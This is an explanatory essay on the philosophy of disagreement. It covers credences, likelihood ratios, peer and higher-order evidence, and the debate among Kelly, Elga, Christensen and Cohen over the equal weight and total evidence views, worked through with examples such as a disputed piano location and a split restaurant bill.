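# Treating Disagreement as Evidence Rather Than Error

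## What a disagreement can tell you

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that asks how people should change their opinions when they learn that somebody else disagrees. Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic, argued that we should suspend judgement on disputes nobody can settle. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when two minds conflict "there must be error somewhere", and that anyone with no more reason to suspect the other mind than their own must become neutral. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, quotes both and rejects their conclusion, and much of the current debate consists of replies to that paper and responses to those replies. Statisticians and economists treat the problem as one of combining probabilities, while psychologists measure how much people actually change their opinions.

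*Disagreement* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two sisters who grew up in the same house. One remembers the family piano in the living room, and the other remembers it in the small den. Neither has an obvious advantage, since both lived there, are honest, and remember their childhood about equally well. Real siblings also differ in what they remember of childhood, and more so when the questions are more detailed. *Concordance of sibling's recall of measures of childhood socioeconomic position* (Ward, 2011) compared the recollections of 1,280 pairs of adult siblings in the United States. Concordance, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.97 on whether their father had a professional occupation and 0.76 on which of nine occupational categories he belonged to.

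### Five explanations

When Clara says "the den", Ruth has at least five explanations to consider:

- Clara misremembers.
- Ruth misremembers.
- They have different information. Perhaps Clara lived at home three years longer, or looked through the family photographs last week.
- They are answering different questions, or by different standards. The family may have moved the piano, so that each sister is right about a different year, or Clara may use the word "den" for what Ruth calls the living room.
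- The piano stood somewhere that neither of them has mentioned, such as the hall.

Several of these possibilities can be true at once, and Ruth should respond differently to each. If Clara has photographs, Ruth should ask to see them; if they mean different rooms, there is nothing to settle. All five assume there is a fact about where the piano stood. Some philosophers take endless dispute in a field, especially ethics, as a sign that the field has no facts to find, but that is a separate inference, and the disagreement about the piano gives no reason to draw it.

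People sometimes disagree about which sources deserve trust or what counts as evidence for what, which leaves them no neutral standard to argue from. Philosophers are split on whether reason can settle such "deep disagreements". Those who say yes point out that a consideration may be a good reason for someone even if they don't recognise it as one.

How often each explanation is right depends on the subject, and people tend to guess badly. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) draws on published research and interviews with experts to list ten causes of expert disagreement. Two concern the expert's competence and motivation. Four concern the information, including which evidence each expert can access and what exactly the words in "X causes Y" refer to. The other four come from the uncertainty of science itself, such as the judgement needed to decide how to frame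 a problem. The paper also reports that laypeople mostly rely on a much narrower set of explanations, many of them about credibility.

Two of these researchers applied the list to the dispute over whether to ban children from social media. The University of Technology Sydney's *Even experts disagree over whether social media is bad for kids* (2025) describes how they annotated articles that academics had written for the website The Conversation. Little of the disagreement concerned the writers themselves. Most of it came from differing definitions: which children, which features of which platforms, and whether "harm" meant loneliness, political polarisation or cyberbullying. The researchers assumed the writers were qualified and did not grade their arguments, so their method was unlikely to find incompetence. The result is still informative about how much disagreement remains when the writers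 are assumed to be competent.

Some apparent conflicts are only conflicts about what to do. "Coffee is bad for your heart" and "coffee prevents type 2 diabetes" can both be true, as Deroover and colleagues note, but the reader still has to decide whether to drink coffee. Disagreeing about a belief leaves different options from disagreeing about an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues are divided, and all of them say the decision is close. Laksha can reasonably suspend judgement on which treatment is better, but she can't put off the choice, because if she keeps investigating for days, she has in effect chosen not to operate. One can restate any dispute over an action as a dispute over the claim "we should do this", which makes the two kinds of disagreement easier to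 discuss together but doesn't remove the need to act.

### Credences and likelihood ratios

"Believe", "disbelieve" and "suspend judgement" are too coarse for most purposes. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Two people who both think the planet is warming still disagree, in the literature's slightly artificial sense of the word, if one has a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.99.

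The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. New evidence changes odds by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.8 that the piano was in the living room, and takes the den to be the only alternative. She thinks that Clara, remembering independently, names the right room four times in five. Clara says "the den". The probability of her saying that is 0.2 if the piano was in the living room and 0.8 if it was in the den, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. This lowers Ruth's odds from 4 to 1 to even, and her credence from 0.8 to 0.5.

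The same two words have a different effect if the explanation for them changes. If Clara never went into either room and is guessing, she is equally likely to say "the den" in either case, so the ratio is 1 and Ruth's credence should stay at 0.8. If "the den" is Clara's name for the room that Ruth calls the living room, then Clara is agreeing with her. The ratio becomes 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and Ruth's credence should rise to about 0.94. The weight of a disagreement therefore depends on how probable the other person's words would be under each possible state of the world, and so on why they said them.

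A high likelihood ratio also does not make a claim probable by itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) works through a test for a condition with a prior probability of 0.5%. The test is positive in 99% of cases where the condition is present and 2% of cases where it is absent. A positive result multiplies the odds by about 50, which still brings them to only 1 to 4. Similarly, a reliable friend's report of something wildly unlikely can be strong evidence and still leave you rightly doubtful.

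### Direct and higher-order evidence

Clara's answer is evidence about where the piano was, and it may also be evidence about how good Ruth's memory is. Philosophers distinguish direct (or first-order) evidence, which concerns the question itself, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how well someone has handled the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* retells the standard illustration, which involves no disagreement. Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her calculation is correct. Then she notices her altitude. At that height pilots risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed, and she knows that pilots who do such calculations there get them right only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on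 how much fuel is in the tank, but many philosophers say she should still become less sure that she has enough, since flying on would be reckless. Others reply that her gauges and maps support the conclusion as strongly as they did before.

Disagreement can raise the same sort of doubt. Chen and Worsnip reconstruct the reasoning in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*. If a given body of evidence justifies only one attitude to a claim (the uniqueness thesis), then two people who have the same evidence and both reason well will agree. So if they disagree, either their evidence differs or at least one of them has reasoned badly. If you and someone who disagrees with you have the same evidence, and they are no more likely than you to have reasoned badly, the chance that you did is at least one half.

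The argument's weak point is the uniqueness thesis, which many philosophers reject. If the same evidence can justify more than one attitude, two people can disagree without either having made a mistake. Even if the thesis is true, the argument shows at most that your belief may be irrational, and irrational beliefs are not especially likely to be false, since people overrate the evidence for true claims as well as for false ones.

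Chen and Worsnip argue that disagreement has a second role as plain testimony. If a reliable person's word would count as evidence to someone with no view on the matter, it is hard to see why it should stop counting for someone who already has one. This role requires only that the speaker be generally reliable, not that the two people share evidence or have equal ability, so it covers far more real disputes. Testimony can also justify a larger change in belief than learning that you are unreliable can. Suppose Ruth learns that her childhood memories are right no more often than a coin toss. She should stop relying on her memory of the living room, but she has gained no reason to favour the den. Clara's word, if Clara's memory is good enough, can justify Ruth in believing it was the den.

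### Peers, superiors and inferiors

An epistemic peer is someone you judge, before the dispute, to be as likely as you are to answer the question correctly. A superior is someone you judge more likely to do so, and an inferior is someone you judge less likely. These ratings depend on the question, so your peer on arithmetic may be your superior on baseball. They also depend on each person's ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distraction and bias. Peers may differ in all of these as long as the differences cancel out. Kelly uses "peer" more strictly, for people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

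By a strict enough standard, nobody has any peers. More often you cannot tell how you compare with the other person, as when a neighbour disagrees with you about next year's property tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but if you have no idea which is heavier, you will make the same decisions as if they weighed the same. By that reasoning, a disagreement with someone whose standing you don't know calls for the same response as a disagreement with a peer.

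Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines peerhood in another way. You count a friend as a peer on some claim if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a person a "conditional peer" and offers two cases to show why the condition matters. Janice and Danny have taken the same mathematics classes for years and get nearly the same grades. When their homework answers have differed, Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither of them 20%. On the next such problem, unless something gives one of them an edge, Danny should think Janice's answer exactly as likely as his own. (He should also keep a fifth of his credence for answers that neither of them gave, which a straight half-and-half split would leave out.)

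In the other case, you are very confident that global warming is happening, and you think Taylor is just as likely as you to judge the matter correctly, because she knows and respects the expert consensus about as well as you do. If she turned out to deny that it is happening, you would put the chance that you were right and she was wrong at over 95%. So you can regard someone as equally reliable in general and still think she is more likely to be the one who is wrong if you disagree.

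The two senses are closer than the case suggests. Imagine that you and Taylor answer 2,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20 of them, and you are right on 19 of those 20. You beat her total by only 18, which is less than one percentage point, so most people would call you equally reliable. If your totals were exactly equal, each of you would have to be right in ten of the disputes, because exactly one person is right whenever two people disagree on a yes-or-no question. So when disagreements are rare, one person can be right in nearly all of them even if the difference in overall reliability is too small to notice.

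Taylor's case can be read another way, and much of the philosophical argument depends on that reading. Your 95% comes from your own confidence that the planet is warming. If you set that confidence aside and compare yourself and Taylor only as judges of such questions, your advantage may disappear. Elga holds that you must set it aside and use the probability you would assign before thinking the issue through, given what you later learn about the circumstances of the dispute.

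### The main positions and two opposite mistakes

The views that philosophers defend differ mainly in what they let you use when a peer disagrees.

- Conciliationism requires you to move towards the peer's opinion.
- The equal weight view is the form of conciliationism on which a peer's assessment counts as much as your own, so that peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would ordinarily both move to 0.5.
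- The steadfast view allows you sometimes to keep your opinion unchanged.
- The right reasons view is a steadfast view on which whoever judged the shared evidence correctly may stay put, and the other should switch.
- The justificationist view makes the size of the move depend on how well justified your belief was before the dispute.
- The total evidence view counts the original evidence alongside the opinions that people have formed about it.

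The independence principle says that your grounds for discounting someone who disagrees with you must not rest on your own reasoning about the disputed question. Equal weight theorists rely on this principle, while justificationists and defenders of the total evidence view reject it.

Whichever explanation is right, people can make two opposite mistakes. One is to dismiss dissent by deciding "they erred" before considering the other four explanations. Readers who attribute every dispute between experts to incompetence or bad motives do this, and they miss whatever the dissenter knew.

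The opposite mistake is to defer to an opinion without any idea of what it is based on. Elga starts with a weather forecaster who knows everything you know about the weather and more. If her probability of rain is 60%, yours should normally be 60% too. But if she became confident that it was going to rain eggplants, you would conclude that she had lost her mind. You also should not copy her forecast when you know something relevant that she does not. Suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and she, unaware of it, puts the chance of rain at 5%. Even if her judgement is flawless, 5% is the wrong probability for you. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, and to work that out you need some idea of what her forecast is based on.

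## The argument for giving a peer's view equal weight

### The restaurant bill

You and four friends finish dinner, agree to add a 20% tip, and split the total evenly. You work out the shares in your head and get $43, but one friend does the same and gets $45. The two of you have done this many times and usually agree, and when you haven't, she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual.

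Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks it is clear that you should become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45. He also thinks, though he finds it slightly less obvious, that you should give the two answers roughly equal credence. Most philosophers who reject conciliationism in general accept this verdict about the bill, so their dispute with conciliationists is mainly about why it is right and how far it extends.

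Your friend's answer is some evidence that she made a mistake, but it is also evidence that you did, so you can't ignore her just because you did the sum and got $43. Christensen compares the disagreement to two watches of the same make and age, both reliable so far, one reading 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of them gives you no reason to trust it more.

Reasoning seems different from a watch, because you followed your own steps and found them convincing, but heard only your friend's result. Christensen answers by asking what each person should think before the disagreement. Suppose two forecasters with the same training and equally good records are about to study the same weather data. Each should say in advance that if one of them puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, both are equally likely to have made a mistake. Each also knows in advance that their own reasoning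 will feel convincing if they disagree. When they do disagree, they learn nothing new from that feeling, so it can't justify a different answer.

The independence principle generalises this by saying that you may not discount someone's opinion because of your own reasoning about the disputed question, though you may discount it on other grounds. If a friend insists that her child is the best violinist in the school, you can give her opinion less weight because parents tend to overrate their children, which you know without judging this child's playing. (A friend who announces a share larger than the whole bill is a harder case.) Christensen points out in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that without some such restriction, a layperson could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that they deny what is true and so must all be wrong.

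The argument applies even when you are extremely confident. In another of Christensen's examples, your friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and you have to add three printed figures to find its number. You add them, compare the sum with the winning number, and find no match. She adds them and says that she has won. Suppose that she isn't joking, that each of you adds correctly 99 times in 100, and that a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. Before she spoke, the odds that she had won were about 1 in 100 million, because the ticket had a one in a million chance of winning and you had a one in a hundred chance of missing a match. If the ticket had lost, she would say that she had won only if she added wrongly and happened to get the winning number, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 million. Her announcement is therefore about 100 million times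 more likely if she won than if she lost, which makes the odds roughly even. You were nearly certain because of general facts about lotteries, which she also accepts, and one piece of addition, which is all that you disagree about.

### Elga's argument from a run of disputes

Elga offers a more general argument, which takes the form of a reduction to absurdity. You and a friend stand at a racecourse and judge which of two horses won. The argument runs as follows:

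1. You count your friend as a peer. Before the race, you think that if the two of you disagree, each is equally likely to be mistaken.
2. Suppose that, once you do disagree, you may favour your own verdict and be 70% confident that you are right.
3. Then the disagreement itself gives you some evidence that you are the better judge, since it is probably a race that you got right and she got wrong.
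4. Over a long series of races, with nobody telling you the results, you may become extremely confident that you have the better record, and so that you are the better judge.
5. But that is absurd. Comparing your verdicts with hers, without finding out who won, can't show you which of you judges better.
6. So you may not favour your own verdict.

The fourth step is simple arithmetic. If you have a 70% chance of being right in each of 100 disputes, and the races are independent, the probability that you were right in more than half of them is over 99.99%. Any figure above 50% makes this nearly certain if the series is long enough. By a similar argument, the figure can't be below 50%, since you could then discover from the disputes alone that you were the worse judge, so it must be exactly 50%.

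Elga models his argument on an older objection to reliabilism, the theory that you can know things by a reliable method without knowing that it is reliable. If that were enough for knowledge, you could look at a red wall, conclude that it is red, note that it had looked red to you, and count this as a success for your eyesight. After enough walls, you would have "confirmed" your colour vision by checking it against itself. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. You would also be bootstrapping if you used your own verdicts to mark a friend's verdicts wrong, then used those marks to judge how reliable the friend is.

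He adds that it makes no difference who actually judged the races better. Even if you were right nearly every time, you could not tell that by comparing your verdicts with hers.

### Why the rule uses a prior probability

Under Elga's rule, the probability you give to being right in a dispute should be the one you would have given to being right in such a dispute before you thought the question through. He uses the earlier estimate because any later one already relies on the disputed reasoning. If you have just calculated $43, you will of course think that anyone who says $45 is probably wrong.

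The rule takes into account what you learn about the circumstances of a disagreement. Suppose the day turns very hot, and you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think clearly in the heat. If you would have said in advance that she'd be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disputes, then 80% is the right probability to give now to her being mistaken. The same rule applies to people you consider better or worse judges than you, for whom the prior figure was not 50%.

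But the circumstances can't include the details of your own reasoning. For a multiplication problem, Elga allows circumstances such as how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee you drank, and whether the problem involves carrying many 1s, if your friend often forgets to carry them. If you added every step of your calculation, working out the "prior" probability would mean doing the multiplication again. The rule would then amount to taking account of everything you know, which nobody disputes but which settles nothing.

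A practical difficulty is that you may have made up your mind years before you met the person who now disagrees, so you had no opinion of them before you considered the question. Elga answers that "prior" need not refer to a time. If you know a celebrity both from meeting her and from the tabloids, you can ask what you would think of her apart from the tabloids, even if you read them first. Likewise, you can ask how reliable you would consider this person if you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question. This works well for a multiplication problem, which you can separate from your other beliefs, but less well when the disputed opinion is connected to most of your other opinions, because you may have little left on which to judge the person.

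### Kelly's total evidence view

Both arguments compare the people who disagree. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that these arguments leave out the evidence those people were judging.

Suppose that a body of evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim (this is Christensen's figure; Kelly's is 0.3). Two peers misread the evidence badly, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They compare notes, split the difference, and settle on 0.8. Neither had a reasonable opinion before they met, and each hears from the other only the same weak considerations they already had. Yet if splitting the difference determines what it is reasonable to believe, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence, and either of them would be wrong to be less confident. Kelly doubts "that rational belief is so easy to come by".

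In a companion case, one peer reads the evidence correctly and has a credence of 0.2, while the other misreads it and has a credence of 0.8. If they give each other's views equal weight, both move to 0.5. They adjust by the same amount, although only one of them made a mistake.

According to Kelly, the trouble in both cases is that the original evidence stops mattering once people have formed opinions about it. He extends the argument to a single person. If the average of the peers' opinions determines what is reasonable for three people to believe, and also for two, it is hard to see why one person's opinion should not determine what is reasonable for that person. But then simply holding a belief would make it reasonable. Anyone who arrived at 0.7 would be reasonable in holding 0.7, and would have been equally reasonable in holding 0.6 if they had arrived at that instead.

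He also complains that equal weight credits people for their general competence and ignores how well they reasoned this time. You may discount a peer who was visibly distracted, since you can notice that without relying on your view of the question, but not one who reasoned badly if your only evidence of it is that you think their answer is wrong.

Kelly thinks that even people who are right should give some weight to others' disagreement. He imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture alone in her study. The proof is sound, and she is justifiably almost certain of it. She then shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it faulty. Kelly says that she should become less certain, even though they are all mistaken. He adds that the first colleague's verdict should already have made her somewhat less certain. Otherwise she could leave each office as confident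 as she entered it, and the whole profession's rejection would not reduce her confidence at all. Kelly gives peers' opinions more weight here than in his earlier paper, where he doubted that a peer's opinion should affect your view when you already have all the peer's evidence.

The total evidence view therefore counts both the proof and the colleagues' verdicts, though Kelly gives no formula for weighing them. When opinion is evenly split, he expects the reasonable credence to lie between 0.5 and what the evidence alone supports. The peer who correctly held 0.2 should therefore move up, but not as far as 0.5. The more people reach their opinions independently, the more those opinions count, and with enough of them the view gives nearly the same results as equal weight.

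It also gives the same results in several of the cases where equal weight seems obviously right. At the racecourse, each spectator has only what they saw, and once they have talked, the two reports balance. Or suppose two people add up ten three-digit numbers in their heads as somebody reads them out, and they get 5,863 and 5,883. By then they have forgotten the individual numbers, so the two totals are all the evidence they have, and nothing favours either. Such cases can't decide between the two views, which give different results when both people still have substantial evidence and one has assessed it better.

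Kelly agrees with Elga that it would be absurd to favour yourself by a fixed percentage in every dispute, but the total evidence view does not recommend that, because in some disputes the evidence will favour your friend. He also thinks disagreements can sometimes show that a person is not your peer. For example, someone in your seminar may seem sensible at first, but over the term you often disagree with him, his arguments strike you as flimsy, and he never quite answers objections. You may then reasonably lower your opinion of him, provided his arguments really were flimsy and you weren't just too attached to your own view to see their merits.

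At the racecourse you compare only verdicts, and Elga seems plainly right that you can't tell from these who is the better judge. In the seminar you also hear how the other person thinks, and people on either side can notice some of the same things, such as his failure to address a question. The independence principle allows you to take these into account. It does forbid you to mark him down merely because his conclusions seem unsupported to you, but Kelly thinks this too can be legitimate when you are right that they are unsupported.

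### A rational response and an irrational belief

Christensen agrees with Kelly that the two peers who settle on 0.8 do not have a rational belief, but he denies that conciliationism implies that they do. Conciliationism describes the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. People who misread the original evidence and then respond properly to something new will usually still have a bad belief, because the earlier mistake still affects it.

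Cohen's *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* illustrates the distinction with an example. Someone believes that London is in France because they consulted a Ouija board. They learn that Obama is in London and infer that he is in France. The inference fits what they already believe, and if they refused to draw it while still believing that London is in France, their beliefs would be incoherent as well as wrong. But they ought to give up the belief about London.

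Kelly had anticipated this reply. On Christensen's account, when the peers who began at 0.2 and 0.8 meet at 0.5, only the one who first read the evidence correctly has a rational belief. But how can the same credence be reasonable for only one of them when both have the same original evidence and know the same facts about what each first thought?

Christensen answers that the same fact can bear differently on different people. Suppose you are in a drug trial and have swallowed a pill with a 50% chance of ruining your algebra without your noticing. You should be much less sure than usual of any algebra you then do, but somebody else who knows about your pill has no reason to doubt their own answer to the same problem. A peer's opinion works in a similar way, because it is a check on your reading of the evidence, and your own reading can't be a check on itself. So the person who began at 0.2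 read the evidence correctly but has a reason to move up, because their peer disagrees. The person who began at 0.8 has no comparable reason to stop at 0.5, since the evidence and their peer's opinion both support 0.2.

This answers Kelly's question, but as Cohen points out, equal weight now applies fully only to people who read the evidence correctly to begin with. It does not settle what the mistaken peer should believe. On the total evidence view, by contrast, that peer should adopt whatever credence all the evidence supports.

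Cohen argues that even the peer who was right should give the other's view equal weight. That person did reason better, but after meeting an equally able dissenter they no longer know that they did. Kelly thinks they still have some reason to believe it, because someone who sees what the evidence supports is usually better justified in trusting their reading than someone who only thinks they see it. Cohen replies that being better justified in trusting your own reading doesn't give you grounds for thinking it is better than your peer's. In the same way, you might have better grounds for trusting your thermometer than I have for trusting mine, but no grounds for thinking that yours works better, since you may know nothing about mine.

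If Cohen is right about the accurate peer, and the mistaken peer should follow all the evidence, then the accurate peer moves from 0.2 to 0.5 while the mistaken peer moves from 0.8 to 0.2. Oddly, the peer who made the mistake ends up with the more accurate reading. Cohen thinks this may just be what happens when one of two people receives misleading evidence and the other does not. He also suggests, more tentatively, that 0.5 could be rational for both, because the dispute makes the mistaken peer consider their own record of good reasoning, evidence that played no part in their first opinion.

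Kelly's example defeats the claim that splitting the difference is enough to make the resulting belief reasonable. Christensen gives that claim up, and he also denies that equal weight always means taking the average. But the example does not show that whoever reasoned better may concede less. That depends on whether they can tell that they reasoned better, and advice to favour the better reasoner is little help when each person sincerely believes they are the better one. Kelly's objection is more useful in practice as a warning against stopping too soon. The peers at 0.7 and 0.9 still have the evidence, and so do the friends with the bill. It is sensible for the friends to give each other's answers equal weight until someone checks the sum, but they still have reason to check it after agreeing on a compromise.

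### Whether equal weight needs uniqueness

Kelly also objects that equal weight is plausible only if the uniqueness thesis is true, and he thinks it is false. If it is false, the same evidence can make both 0.6 and 0.7 reasonable credences. When two peers hold those credences and know that both are reasonable, it is hard to see why either should have to change theirs.

Christensen uses two doctors who share a patient to test the idea that both sides of a disagreement might be equally reasonable. One is 65% confident in theory A, because it is simpler, and 35% confident in theory B. The other reverses the figures, because B fits the data slightly better. If A is true, the treatment most likely to save the patient is excruciatingly painful. It would be strange for the first doctor to admit that the colleague's figures have just as much support and then order the painful treatment. Christensen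 concludes that the first doctor must either think the colleague has weighed the considerations wrongly or move towards the colleague's view.

Cohen explains why you should move even if uniqueness is false. When two different credences are equally reasonable, one is still more accurate than the other. If the claim is true, 0.7 is closer to the truth than 0.6, and if it is false, 0.6 is closer. When you have no reason to think your own figure is the more accurate, you have a reason to move towards your peer's. Elga says his rule does not presuppose uniqueness either. Christensen once thought the two ideas were closely linked, but in an interview with the website 3:16 he said he had "completely changed" his mind and now sees them as "pretty much separate issues".

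### Whether you owe it to the other person

So far the reason to conciliate has been that you may be wrong. In 2013 the philosopher Fabienne Peter proposed another reason, that people who deliberate as equals are accountable to each other for what they believe. If someone is standing on your foot, you can point out that pain is bad, which is a reason for anyone to help. You can also say "get off my foot", which gives them a reason because you are entitled to demand it. On Peter's account, a peer's disagreement is more like the demand, because it gives you a reason to conciliate that comes from your accountability to them.

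Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue in *Conciliation without Command* (2026) that the evidence is enough to explain why you should move toward a peer's view. They imagine two equally reliable logicians, Gargi and Maitreyi, who disagree about whether some premises entail a conclusion. Gargi's credence is 0.9 and Maitreyi's is 0.1, and Chaturvedi and Kashyap conclude that Gargi should move to 0.5. In a second case, there is no Maitreyi, and Gargi learns that she has taken a drug under which she gets such problems right only half the time, however sure she feels. They argue that she should again move to 0.5 for the same reason, even though there is nobody she could owe it to.

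They also consider a peer who worked on your question, reached the opposite answer, and died without knowing you existed. You should still become less confident when you learn of their answer. The dead can't make demands on you or hold you to account, so your reason to do so can't come from a relationship of accountability.

These cases show that you can have reason to conciliate without such a relationship. They don't show that a living colleague's claim on you adds nothing to that reason. To support that conclusion, Chaturvedi and Kashyap rely on their explanation being simpler. People can usually release you from what you owe them. But if your friend at the restaurant said "never mind me, think what you like", you would be no less likely to have made a mistake in the sum, so your reason to conciliate would remain, which also supports their view.

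Treating disagreement as evidence also explains which alternative you should take more seriously. If a multiple-choice problem offers 23, 25, 28 and 29, and you choose 28 while your peer chooses 25, you should now think 25 is more likely than 23 or 29, because her choice also counts as testimony for it.

None of this rules out other obligations. Chaturvedi and Kashyap report that Ripley Stroud argued in 2025 for a moral duty to conciliate, based on respect for the peer's authority on the question, and they regard this as compatible with their own view. They also draw on Will Fleisher's 2025 account of science and public deliberation as shared practices with their own rules. For instance, a scientist who quietly lowers her credence after a co-author objects may have responded correctly to the evidence but still owe the co-author a reply.

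## When a dissenter may be discounted

The equal weight view applies to people you count as peers, so it matters when you may decide that someone isn't one. You can give less weight to a person who was drunk or in a hurry, or who had seen only half the evidence. The decision is harder when your main reason to doubt someone is that they disagree with you.

### An answer larger than the whole bill

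In the restaurant example, you have worked out that each of the five of you owes $43. This time your friend says that each of you owes $450, although the printed total is under $200. Hardly anyone would say that you should now give her answer as much credence as your own, even though you had thought her as good as you at this sort of sum.

You can reject $450 without relying on your own sum, because one person's share of a bill can't be larger than the bill. Your friend would accept that too, so you aren't assuming that your own answer is right. Elga discusses a similar case, in which you get $28 and your friend gets $280, and asks what you would have said before either of you did the arithmetic. You'd probably have said that in an ordinary disagreement each of you was equally likely to be wrong, but that if her answer struck you as absurd, the mistake was likely to be hers. This reasoning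 works only while you don't know what she thinks of your answer. If $28 strikes her as equally absurd, and each of you has had to back down in about half of such disagreements in the past, Elga accepts that you should treat the two answers as equally likely.

Christensen considers a version in which neither answer is absurd. You get $43 and your friend gets $45. You worked the sum out on paper, checked it, and repeated it several times on a calculator, and she assures you that she did the same. Many people feel that you should remain nearly certain of $43 and suspect that something odd has happened to your friend. Yet your only reason for suspecting her seems to be your own answer, which you may not use under the independence principle.

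The philosopher Jennifer Lackey explains the case with what she calls personal information. You know that you aren't joking, that you were paying attention and that you haven't taken any drugs, and you can't be nearly as sure of these things about your friend. As Besong describes Lackey's view, how far you should revise your belief depends on both this information and how much confidence in your answer was justified. Your well-founded certainty about $43 therefore affects how far you should revise it, and Lackey concludes that the independence principle is false.

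Christensen accepts the point about personal information but not the conclusion. Two people who had each checked a simple sum so thoroughly would almost never sincerely report different results. If their reports do differ, one of them was probably joking, lying, or checking without paying attention. You can rule out most of these explanations for yourself but not for the other person. This reasoning doesn't depend on your answer being $43, so you could have gone through it before the bill arrived.

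Knowing that you aren't joking hardly helps when you and your friend each do the sum once in your heads. Suppose, for illustration, that each of you makes a slip one time in 20, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that your friend is joking. Slips are so much more common than jokes that this knowledge raises the chance that you are the one who is right only from 50% to about 50.5%. If careful checking cuts the chance of a slip to one in a million for each of you, a joke on her side is about 1,000 times more likely than a slip on yours, and the chance that you are right rises to about 99.9%.

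Christensen's explanation seems better because it shows what the checking contributes. Careful checking makes you confident, but it also makes honest mistakes rare, so you can suspect a strange explanation when your friend disagrees. Oddly, if your friend was sincere and alert, she can reason about you in the same way. Both of you may then reasonably stand firm, although at least one of you is wrong, because each of you has evidence about your own state of mind that the other lacks. The sensible response is to redo the sum together.

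### Insincere and strategic dissent

People have many reasons to say things they don't believe. A seller tells you your offer is too low, a barrister argues for the client, and a committee may ask one member to oppose whatever the others propose. What such people say is evidence only to the extent that it depends on what they think.

In Ruth and Clara's dispute about the piano, Ruth assumed that Clara was honestly reporting a memory that was right four times in five, so Clara's answer lowered Ruth's credence that the piano was in the living room from 0.8 to 0.5. Suppose instead that Clara has bet money on the den, and that she says "the den" four times in five even when she remembers the living room. She would then say it 84% of the time if the piano was in the living room and 96% of the time if it was in the den, so her answer should lower Ruth's credence only to about 0.78.

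Ruth needs some reason to suspect that Clara is dishonest, such as knowing about the bet. The disagreement alone is poor evidence of this, since honest people often misremember their childhoods. Disagreement suggests insincerity only where honest mistakes are rare. In Christensen's most extreme examples, a friend tells you with a straight face that 2 + 2 = 5, or that nobody else is sitting at your table, and you should think she is far more likely to be teasing you than to believe it. Even a person whose word counts for little can still give you a good argument or show you a photograph, which you can examine for yourself.

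### A stranger who disagrees about everything

Kelly's seminar example suggested that someone's repeated disagreements with you could show that he isn't your peer. Christensen argues that you can sometimes reach this conclusion without using your own answers to grade his. Suppose everybody owns a different almanac. Of these almanacs, 99% are right 98% of the time. The other 1% come from a careless publisher called Acme and are right 1% of the time. You have excellent reason to think yours is good, because you bought it from a reliable publisher, but you know nothing about a stranger's almanac.

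If the two almanacs disagree about one fact, you should become much less sure of what yours says. If they disagree about 17 facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly an Acme, and since yours isn't, his must be. You can then go back to trusting your own almanac, even about the first fact. With yes-or-no questions and independent errors, this happens quickly. Your confidence in the first entry falls from 98% to 60% after one disagreement, recovers to 93% after a second in a row, and passes 99% after a third. (It ends up higher than it began because an Acme is so often wrong that its disagreement counts in your favour.)

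The argument works only if you are surer of your own reliability than of a stranger's. You can check who published your almanac. The closest check on your own judgement would be something like exam results or a record of predictions that came true. Feeling competent is not such a check, because people who reason badly often feel competent too.

### Moral and political disputes

On most interesting questions in politics, ethics and religion, people you consider thoughtful and well informed hold a wide range of opinions. If you gave all those opinions equal weight, it seems you would have to suspend judgement on almost everything controversial. Critics of the equal weight view say that rationality can't require such spinelessness.

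Elga replies that in these disputes you usually don't count your opponents as peers. Unlike a multiplication problem, the disputed question is hard to separate from your other opinions. Suppose Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the mistaken one if they disagree about it. The equal weight view then doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's disagreement should even make Ann more confident.

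Elga says everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, though his rule can look like a recommendation to listen only to people who already agree with you. The rule concerns how far to change your view when you don't know the other person's reasons, or know them and don't find them convincing. People don't agree with their political allies about everything. A friend who differs from you a little on related questions may be almost as likely as you to be right about a new one, and if so, you should change your view a good deal when she disagrees. Elga thinks his rule requires far more deference than most people show.

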